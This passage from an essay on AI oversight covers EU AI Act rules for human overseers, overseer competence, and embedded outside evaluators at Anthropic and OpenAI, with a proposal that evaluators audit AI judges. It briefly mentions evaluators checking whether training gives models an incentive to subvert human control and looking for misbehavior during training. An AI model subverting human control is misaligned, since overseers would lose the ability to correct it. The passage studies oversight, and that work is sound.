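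The public's role also requires different preparation. Participants need to understand what they are choosing and see examples of what a rule would do, but they don't need a high d'. They also need to take part again when the developer makes major changes to the text, because approval of the old version doesn't cover the new one.

Even a constitution that the public had fully approved would need reference labels. If voters ask for "impartial" answers, an AI judge might apply this by giving every position equal space, including false ones. Voters could label a few hundred comparisons themselves, without seeing the judge's verdicts, to check whether the judge applies their rule as they meant it.

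### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or that schools use to grade exams. Providers that put these systems on the market must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the outputs, and override or reverse them.

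Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This addresses two of the conditions for an effective overseer, knowledge and power, more directly than motivation or exhaustion.

The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. The EU has since moved to postpone that date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

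These articles generally don't cover people who review preference labels for a general-purpose assistant, because training such an assistant is not itself a high-risk use. The articles could apply later, for example if a company builds a hiring tool on the model.

Even where they apply, the articles contain little about maintaining competence. Unlike the US rules for reactor operators, they don't require a minimum amount of practice, regular tests or a supervised return after a long absence. An employer could train an overseer once, have them approve an AI's recommendations for three years, and find it hard to say when the overseer had stopped being competent. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. One such requirement is awareness of automation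 bias, but warnings didn't stop the labelers in the Google DeepMind study from relying too much on the AI.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some of this work needs people who don't depend on the developer, because a company has an incentive not to find a serious fault just before a release. Until recently, outsiders rarely saw how a model was trained. They mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let some of them work inside the companies.

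Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. It said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team has six members, with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can make the team remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture.

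Redactions can still leave readers with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on the evaluators' skill, and outside evaluators can lose skill or fail to acquire it, just as a developer's staff can.

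OpenAI took a narrower approach. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it named four assessors: METR and the research organizations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can receive, among other things, training and evaluation data, source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to the company's description, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

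OpenAI's assessors will see some training data. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints and records of what the model did during training. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to the organization's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. That would be hard to answer without examining whatever gave the rewards, which could include an AI judge.

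However, the list of access that Mowshowitz quotes doesn't name AI judges, and the tasks he describes don't include auditing preference labels. Access like that of a risk-assessment team at Anthropic could well extend to the AI judge and its labels, but METR's stated subjects are the company's risks, incidents and practices. The closest match to an audit of AI feedback is a separate proposal from Apollo Research for outside assessments of whole training runs. These could cover reward signals, fine-tuning datasets and how the developer responded to warning signs.

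OpenAI's terms also limit the assessors' independence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the conditions of its six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of what the company had promised.

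Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

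A standard could include a small audit of the AI judge. The evaluators would judge a random sample of the comparisons it had labeled, without seeing its labels, and publish how often they disagreed with it and on what kinds of questions. This would require much less access than METR already has at Anthropic. GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and an audit on that schedule would also give them regular practice at judging without AI help.
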